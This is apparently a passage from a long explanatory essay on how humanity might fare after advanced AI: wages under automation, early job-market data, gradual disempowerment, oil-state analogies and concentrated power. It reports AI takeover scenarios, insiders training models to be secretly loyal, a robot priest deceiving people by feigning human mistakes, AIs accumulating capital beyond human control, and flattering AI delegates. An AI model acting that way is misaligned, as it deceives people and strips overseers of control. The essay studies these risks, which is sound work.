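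Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a deeper objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence to have strange preferences, because training rewards behaviour and does not determine what a mind ends up wanting. Even if some of these preferences involved something like people, humans as they are would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. Similarly, people liked some things about wolves but turned them into dogs over thousands of years. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves.

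An AI trained to please its users might similarly develop a preference for grateful messages. Real people complain, sleep and change their minds, so it could get more gratitude by making simpler creatures that are always delighted. The scenario *AI 2027* has a similar ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone and later keeps engineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* calls this being "Corgi-ized" and argues that the scenario is unconvincing because it treats AI as a machine god.

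Christiano's argument instead relies on AI giving a little weight to what existing beings want for themselves, rather than enjoying having humans around as an owner enjoys a dog. Most people don't want to be turned into something else, so an AI with this kind of concern would treat them more like wards than pets. Soares answers that this is one very specific form of kindness among countless things an AI might care about slightly, so there is little reason to expect it. Training on human writing is a possible reason, since people often express this kind of respect, but an AI could understand the value without having it.

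### Comfort on a tiny share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will most likely survive but without power. Training on human writing may leave AI with about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to keep the octopuses from suffering or dying out if doing so was safe and took few resources, but they wouldn't give them half the Earth.

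The essay expects such an AI to treat people well, within limits. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them, and conquerors mistreated people whose labour or land they wanted. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to make them miserable. It could also share its medicine and technology while giving up very little, because only matter and energy would be scarce. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much energy as people use today, enough for everyone to live far better.

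People would still lose nearly everything they might have had. The essay estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars and humanity keeps only the Sun, it gets one star in 400 billion billion. With so little matter and energy, people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and their civilisation would run out of resources sooner. The loss would be permanent if the AIs also prevented their own values from changing. The essay therefore favours a long pause before anyone builds such AI, since humanity would lose much less by waiting even 1,000 years than by giving up all those stars.

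An AI could spend anything from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources on people, a millionfold range, without giving them much influence. Being kept and cared for is therefore less fragile than one commenter claims. The commenter argues that an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. The greater danger is that the AI gives human survival no weight at all. Another commenter thinks such an AI might still preserve people to show possible aliens, or its own later versions, that it can be trusted. That would be a reason to keep some humans, though not necessarily all of them, and a recording of them might be enough.

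One commenter defending the essay accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might not keep anyone alive. It could use the Earth for its own purposes and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs acting as the first society until the new humans had learned how to live. The commenter counts this as preserving the future of humanity, although everyone now living would be dead.

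## Would human work keep its value?

All four outcomes assume that most people can no longer live on what they earn. If wages held up, people could still vote for a basic income, buy implants or let an AI govern them, but nobody would need to do so to get by. The first question is therefore what will happen to wages. Losing work might make people unhappy however much money they had, but that is a separate question from whether anyone would pay them to work.

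### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work where it gives up least. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. In the same way, people might still have something worth selling in an economy full of machines that outperform them.

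The principle does not say how much they would earn. Suppose businesses need two services, checking invoices and translating documents.

| | Invoices checked per hour | Pages translated per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 10 | 2 |
| Server | 100 | 40 |

The server is better at both tasks, but the worker gives up five invoices for every page she translates, while the server gives up only two and a half. It therefore makes sense for her to check invoices and the server to translate. However, she can never earn more per hour than a tenth of the price of a server-hour, because an employer could rent a server for six minutes to check the ten invoices she checks in an hour. If the price of a server-hour falls from $200 to $20, the most she can earn falls from $20 an hour to $2.

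She gains from trade even then. A translated page now costs 50 cents, so the $2 she earns in an hour buys four pages, twice as many as she could translate herself in that time. But $2 an hour won't pay the rent on a flat unless housing has become much cheaper too.

The example also assumes that employing her takes no effort. An hour of her work saves six minutes of server time. If an AI needs more than six minutes to explain the job and correct her mistakes, it would do better without her, even if she worked for nothing. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the hope that an AI might trade with people even if they were like ants compared to it, because it would always have other uses for its time. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, but people have no way to tell them what to do.

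### Does human work have a ceiling?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages depend on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh divide work into many tiny tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. As computers improve, machines can do increasingly difficult tasks. Finished goods require every kind of task, so the ones machines can't do become bottlenecks, and people who do them can earn more.

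In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines can eventually do all of them, and a worker then earns only what it would cost to use a machine in her place. Korinek and Suh think there might be such a limit because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is no limit, people always have something left to do, but their wages depend on how fast automation pushes them into fewer tasks compared with how fast investment gives each of them more equipment. The table shows what the model's formula gives for the values used in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

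| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | Wages fall to the return on capital and stay there |

No country has ever sustained growth of 18% a year, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. Faster automation raises wages up to a point and then lowers them, even though there is always some work that only people can do.

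Two of their simulations assume that machines learn to do everything, one within 20 years and the other within five. They took these dates from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. In the 20-year simulation, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year simulation, they collapse after about three years. With the model's starting values, the wage ends up nearly two thirds lower than it began, while output grows by 18% a year.

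In another, more hopeful simulation, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, which might include most office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, when there is enough new equipment to make human workers scarce again. Someone who lost a job at 55 might retire before the recovery.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If they account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow and human tasks have no limit, because the shortage holds back investment. Automating research improves the outlook, since better technology can make the remaining workers more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model.

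### Wages above zero, a share near zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do any job if they have enough computing power, and asks which jobs they would take. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food. He calls other work supplementary. An economy could grow forever with the same number of potters and hotel receptionists, and their services would not become impossibly expensive.

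Restrepo, an economist at Yale, concludes that machines would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds where people have a comparative advantage. The number of people is limited, so if only people did these jobs, the jobs would hold back everything else as the supply of machines grew. Owners would therefore assign some machines to this work. In the invoice example, companies that kept buying more translation would eventually need more invoices checked than people could manage.

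The value of a person's work then depends on how much computing it saves:

wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to do the same work

This wage stays above zero because computing power always has another productive use. People doing supplementary work earn even less than the formula gives, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. Output keeps growing with the number of computers, so the labour share approaches zero. A worker might earn the same amount for a century while the economy became a thousand times larger.

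The labour share might take a long time to fall that far. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all existing computers together manage about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If machines need as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, his formula guarantees a labour share below 10% only when they have nine times the computing power of all 8.3 billion people. Total computing power would have to double another 20 to 26 times to reach that level. The share would fall sooner if machines could do the work with less computing than a brain uses.

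Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before such AI existed. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they work in the AI economy instead, it must pay at least as well. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or other scarce resources, although he thinks AI might increase the supply of these. Individual workers could still lose a lot, especially if a sudden technical advance automated the last task their skills were good for.

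The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo compares the new economy with one that has no computing power. Workers today earn more because they use machines, and they could lose those extra earnings. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages fall to exactly what people would earn if they had no equipment. Wages therefore end up at a similar level in both models.

### Work that might stay human

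People sometimes pay for something partly because a human does it. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but crowds still watch the Olympic 100 metres. A believer may want a priest to hear her confession, and a collector may lose interest in a painting after learning that a machine made it. If customers insist on a human, no amount of computing can replace one, and Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply.

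Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is convincing where people mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or worship, where the human is part of what they want.

A small amount of human work could still support good wages in a large enough economy. Suppose the labour share fell from 60% to 10% because people spent a tenth of their income on services from other people and machines did everything else. Total pay would rise by two thirds if output grew tenfold, but fall by two thirds if output only doubled.

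Some of these jobs would spread the money more widely than others. Sport makes a few players rich because millions of people can watch the same footballer. A carer can sit with only one patient at a time, so care could employ many people if enough patients preferred human company and could pay for it.

Society might also reserve jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They also explain why some might disappear. If AI judges proved much fairer, it would become hard to justify sending defendants to human ones. Customers also couldn't insist on a human if they couldn't tell humans from machines, and a robot priest might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

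The law already requires humans for some jobs. American airlines, for example, must have at least two pilots in the cockpit, although software can do much of the flying. A government could extend such rules to slow automation across the economy. When Korinek and Suh simulate this, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the lost output grows until the country is giving up almost everything it could have produced. Voters would have to keep accepting that loss while countries without such rules grew richer.

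Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. A model can learn to draft contracts from text, but a robot plumber has to cope with a different leak in every house, and somebody has to build and repair the robot. The AI boom has also created manual jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 American construction jobs since 2022 beyond the industry's normal growth, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). But this demand would protect human wages permanently only if robots never learned to do construction work.

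Daron Acemoglu forecasts modest effects from AI without assuming that any job will stay human permanently. He estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. If AI took over half of all work and halved its cost, the same calculation would give a gain of 25%. Economists who expect much larger effects can therefore accept his method but reject his figures, which come from studies of early language models. His estimate covers only ten years, so it is of little use for predicting wages under full automation.

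### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, AI had not caused a visible collapse in employment. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do.

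Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it grew by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of others their age. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

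Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than the practical knowledge people gain on the job.

Critics have suggested other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. David Deming of Harvard suspects remote work. He says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018.

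| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains little, but education explains about half. After adjusting for all three, the result is no longer statistically significant, and the margin of error includes both no effect and an effect as large as the original estimate. AI could still be a cause, because adjusting for education could hide its effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university. The gap also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

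AI is a less plausible cause of the earliest decline. Employ America, a think tank, notes that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that recent graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years. By December 2026, Goldman Sachs put the figure at 25% of business establishments. IBTimes UK points out that part of that increase comes from the Census Bureau asking about more uses of AI from November 2025.

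Unemployment among recent American graduates has not jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official American household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They compared summers because that is when most graduates look for work. Unemployment was 7.3% in summer 2026, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had not been looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

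Both American studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop doesn't appear in the payroll figures for programmers, but she isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's method would miss this kind of harm. They also think 2026 may be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect on graduates to show, and that later classes could do worse.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 14% after late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Yet total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed German occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. An EU study described in the same article found that hiring in occupations that use AI heavily had slowed by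 similar proportions for younger and older workers.

In Canada, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were driving the decline, hiring would have fallen more in the jobs it could more easily replace.

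French data suggest that AI may affect experienced workers too. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a job-vacancy study by the insurer Coface and a French research group. An extra ten percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one. However, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Employers can advertise fewer jobs without shrinking if fewer staff leave.

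Announced layoffs blamed on AI are still small compared with normal turnover. American employers blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, but they lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. They may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or leave jobs unfilled without announcing it.

Early job losses would not show that work was disappearing for good. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American records on new and established firms, going back to 1978, to argue that job losses show up before job creation. An employer can stop hiring junior programmers this year, but the companies that would employ them in new kinds of work may not exist yet.

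### What would settle the disagreement

The best evidence that human work was losing its value would be a labour share that kept falling for years while the economy grew unusually fast. Either change alone would be weak evidence. The American labour share has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, with slow growth and mostly without AI. Fast growth with a stable labour share would mean that workers were sharing in the gains, as the bottleneck view predicts. Acemoglu expects growth to barely change.

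Rising wages would not rule out a later collapse, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise until automation is nearly complete. Pay in jobs that machines can't yet do would be more informative. If the work of electricians and carers is a lasting bottleneck, their pay should keep climbing as machines make other things cheaper. If their pay rises and then drops as robots enter their trades, Restrepo's account would look stronger. Recessions and recoveries also move wages and the labour share for a year or two at a time, so any of these patterns would have to last longer than that to count as evidence.

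## Would people keep power and property once their work is not needed?

If wages collapse, people will need to live on shares, land or government payments, which they can do only as long as others honour their claims to these. Governments and companies now have selfish reasons to treat people reasonably well, because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Once machines fill those roles, a basic income might last for centuries, or it might be a step towards dependence on whoever controls the machines.

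### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI tried to seize it. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence because institutions need them, since a government that treats its people badly enough loses the help it relies on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

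An American café sells coffee to people who have money, and most of them get that money from wages. If machines did the work and nobody replaced the lost wages, companies would look for other customers. Those customers might be automated companies that buy chips and electricity from one another.

Governments need people in more ways than companies do. They tax people's earnings, so they gain from educating them and keeping them healthy. They recruit soldiers and police officers who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and they rely on officials and judges who can apply a harsh law leniently. AI could take over all of this work and help governments predict and suppress protests. Elections might continue, but ministers would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

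Culture could also stop serving people's interests. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AIs wrote, shared and consumed most stories and arguments, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted so much about Sydney that the persona entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then get unrelated models to imitate it.

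Each loss makes the others more likely. A company that replaces its staff has more money for lobbying, and weaker rules then let it replace more people. Remedies can also backfire. A basic income funded by taxes on AI would replace lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money. *AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that growth from AI could pay for better public services without higher tax rates. Governments may be able to afford this, but Kulveit and colleagues ask why they would still want to spend the money on people.

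People might foresee that they will lose power and prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Voters who were losing their jobs could elect a government that slowed that progress. But a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down alone may grow weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

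*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their citizens badly, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A ruler who can sell oil abroad gains little from educating the population. A government living on taxes from AI companies would gain just as little, so it would have less reason to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still need.

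If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its government revenue from oil, while company taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022.

### Growing richer while owning less

People could also lose power without losing any money. Suppose two groups start with equal capital that earns 5% a year. The spenders live on two percentage points of that return and reinvest the other three. The savers, which might be automated companies, reinvest everything.

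| Years | Spenders' wealth, as a multiple of the start | Savers' wealth, as a multiple of the start | Spenders' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 19 | 132 | 13% |
| 200 | 369 | 17,293 | 2% |

After a century, the spenders are about 19 times richer and can spend 19 times as much each year. They own only about 13% of the capital, although nobody has stolen from them. If they care only about comfort, they have done very well, but their share matters when they vote as shareholders, pay for political campaigns or bid against the savers for something scarce.

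Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", and use "absolute disempowerment" for when people struggle to meet even their basic needs. The first can lead to the second. In the example, total wealth grows about 75-fold in a century, while the spenders become 19 times richer. If the price of land rose as much as total wealth, the spenders could afford only a quarter as much land as when they started.

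*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that wealth shares will freeze after full automation, because everyone will have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. But people would also have to reinvest the same proportion of what they earn, which is hard for those who need the money for food. A tax could make up the difference. Suppose savers and spenders start with equal capital, which grows at 5% a year for savers and 3% for spenders. If the savers paid the spenders 1% of their capital each year, both groups' capital would grow at 4% and their shares would stay equal, for as long as the spenders could collect the tax. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that a global and highly progressive tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous.

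Even the assumption of equal returns may be too optimistic. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares human investors with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the governments when the Industrial Revolution began. New factories and railways needed enormous investment, which should have favored the aristocrats, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence.

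Millidge's explanation is that new technology creates new kinds of capital. A landowner who knew which fields produced the best wheat had no special insight into steel mills. Buying a share of everything would solve this problem, but much of the growth comes from young companies that outsiders can't invest in. Trammell cites Elon Musk's xAI, which was open to investment from the sultan of Oman but not directly from Americans saving for retirement.

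Founders and managers also keep part of what they create. If AIs acting for themselves did the same, they could build up capital even in an economy that people once owned completely. If existing owners lose 1% of their share each time a new generation of companies replaces the old, they still own 37% after 100 generations. But Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value in each generation. Even if they keep half, they own less than 1% after seven generations.

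Owning a company doesn't guarantee control of it either. Shareholders usually know far less about a business than its managers do, and the gap would be wider if the managers were AIs that worked too fast for any human to follow. So people might lose control of their companies well before they lost ownership.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. But revolutions ruined many other noble families, and those who stayed rich no longer run their countries. In 1999 the British Parliament removed all but 92 hereditary peers from the House of Lords. Millidge predicts something similar for humanity, a loss of power even though he thinks almost everyone may live in far greater abundance than today.

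Another commenter objects, more seriously, that if AI managers were completely loyal, their human owners would lose little to them and would know as much as any rival. It would be as if every aristocrat had employed brilliant industrialists who wanted only to enrich the family. Millidge's argument therefore depends on some AIs acquiring wealth for themselves. He would prevent this by banning AIs that can support and copy themselves without human control, and he sees little commercial reason to build them. Several commenters disagree about the commercial reason, because an agent that can pursue goals for years is more useful than one that can't.

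*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the comparison with the aristocracy to argue the opposite, that people and AIs could come to share power peacefully. Few people today regret that dukes lost control of the economy. But the dukes' tenants, who gained from the change, were human too, so anyone who uses the comparison to welcome AI has to show that AIs also deserve a share of power.

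### What happened in oil states

Oil states offer the closest evidence on how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

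Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos, for example, had good reason to win people over because he took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south. The theory that oil money makes rulers neglect their people is therefore too simple. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats a crude version of it by claiming that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Still, Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

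The Gulf monarchies show that people can receive a generous income for decades without gaining power. Kuwait was a partial exception, with an elected parliament that could question ministers. In May 2024 its emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, and citizenship normally entitles someone to a share of the oil wealth.

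The Gulf also shows that being needed does not guarantee power. Foreigners make up more than 90% of Qatar's workforce, but they can't vote and the government can deport them. Citizens receive most of the benefits of the country's gas, although the economy could manage without most of their work. Workers who are easy to replace have little leverage, however essential their jobs. Citizens have more leverage because they are hard to expel and could cause serious trouble.

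Norway is the best counter-example to the resource curse. It saved much of its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969. Oil also provides only about 30% of government revenue, so the state still needs people to work and pay taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a huge windfall, but not what happens when a government no longer needs its workers.

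Alaska depends on oil more heavily and has had no state income tax since 1980. Its Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and votes have protected the fund better than the dividend. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government services, 83% of voters said no. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The legislature now decides the amount each year.

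Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries back to 1800 and found no general effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep more of its profits. A 2019 study found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money from AI first. If a public fund owned half the AI industry, the money would go to the government first, whereas shares in citizens' own names would pay them directly.

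### Votes for people with little economic power

The history of voting partly supports the view that people gain rights by being useful. Americans lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Britain gave many women the vote in 1918, after they had filled men's jobs during the First World War.

Other groups gained rights when few people depended on them. Aboriginal Australians gained the right to vote in national elections in 1962. They were about 1% of the population in 1967, when 91% of voters approved removing discriminatory passages about them from the constitution in a referendum. In 1990, the US Congress banned discrimination against disabled people, many of whom had never been allowed to work. Retired people produce little for the market, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

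These cases show that moral arguments and votes can work without economic leverage. But all of these groups had allies whose work was still needed. Under full automation, no humans would have that leverage, so a campaign for human rights would have to persuade whoever controlled the machines.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that democracy can hold powerful owners to account even today. It quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that despite universal suffrage, "American voters were powerless against owners". Polanyi's claim is too strong, since the United States introduced a permanent income tax in 1913 and taxed the highest incomes at 94% by the end of the Second World War. But the government needed millions of soldiers and factory workers during the war, so the high tax rate also fits the theory that people had influence because they were useful.

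### How people might keep their power

A constitution could stop an ordinary majority from taking away a basic income or people's property. Evidence from oil states suggests that such protections work best if a country has them before the money arrives. But someone still has to enforce them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press, but the secret police arrested well over a million people in the next two years.

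Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines people still voting while AI makes the real decisions. His remedies include protected budgets for institutions that plan far ahead, and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important choices themselves to stay in practice, even if AI would be faster. The paper's simulations give dates for the loss of human control, but these depend on its assumptions and are not evidence about real governments.

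People can hand work to AI without losing power over it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. These would need to work in practice. If a government can't pay pensions for a month without its AI, its legal right to switch the AI off gives it little control.

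AI could also help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving each person an AI delegate that argues for them and keeps up with a fast-moving economy, like the representatives in Scott Alexander's Parliament of Angels. But a delegate might shape what its owner wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how someone can lose control to an adviser because the advice changes how much influence the adviser has later.

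*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It counts the AI's influence as harmful if it leaves people with false beliefs or values that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Following the AI's advice doesn't count as harmful in itself. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of such harm, but users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly. Companies that compete for satisfied users might therefore build delegates that flatter people instead of representing them well.

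Machines might want to preserve property rights. Hanson expects uploads to respect human property because the same laws protect their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI and proposes giving AIs legal ownership of the computers they run on and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. An AI with secure property would have less to gain from a violent takeover and more to lose. If one AI tried it anyway, the others would have a reason to help people stop it.

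A productive economy needs clear ownership. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that when nobody knows who owns a piece of land, people neglect it, fight over it and can't borrow against it. But machines could have excellent property laws among themselves without extending them to people. American settlers took their own property rights seriously while seizing land from Native Americans, often by legal means. An 1887 law divided tribal land into private plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. By 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million.

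Property rights for AIs would also let them accumulate wealth, which is how Millidge expects people to lose their economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AIs hold assets through special companies. It replies to this concern that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, and adds that taxing AIs might do less damage than taxing people, because AIs may not want to work less. This is a good answer as long as people still control the tax authority.

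### When a few people hold the power

A small group of people could also end up in control, with AI that obeys them perfectly. Making AI more obedient makes this danger worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that nobody can build a dictatorship with an AI that ignores instructions. A very capable AI that does what its operators want would give them more power than any technology has given anyone. They conclude that many current methods of making AI follow human goals plausibly increase this risk, though they think better methods could in principle avoid it.

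The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates Alexander's point that a would-be tyrant needs soldiers who cooperate. Hardliners who had seized power wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of an elite unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of obedient machines would have stormed the building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), add that someone inside an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to them. If a government then used those models throughout its armed forces, it might not discover the secret loyalty until it was too late.

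Power could also become concentrated through ordinary business. *From human capital to asset ownership* (Tholen, 2026) analyses AI as a "rentier asset", which earns money for its owner much as a building earns rent. If every company needs AI to function, a few owners could collect a share of nearly everything the economy produces, though competition between AI companies would limit what they could charge. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) says AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, but explores an unlikely outcome in which it concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

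Rule by a few people has some advantages over rule by AI. Human rulers have families and friends outside the ruling group, and they eventually die, unless AI finds a way to prevent it. Even modest generosity could keep everyone comfortable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would take a few years.

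But people can be cruel in ways that an indifferent machine would not be. Human rulers have often tortured opponents and persecuted minorities. A dictator's rule might also become permanent, because machines could enforce his wishes long after his death.

Limits on what AIs can own would not stop a person from using AIs to seize power, but independent inspections for hidden loyalties would help. Alexander describes AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself. They would protect people from human tyrants only if they judged correctly when to disobey.

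## Can people live well without being needed?

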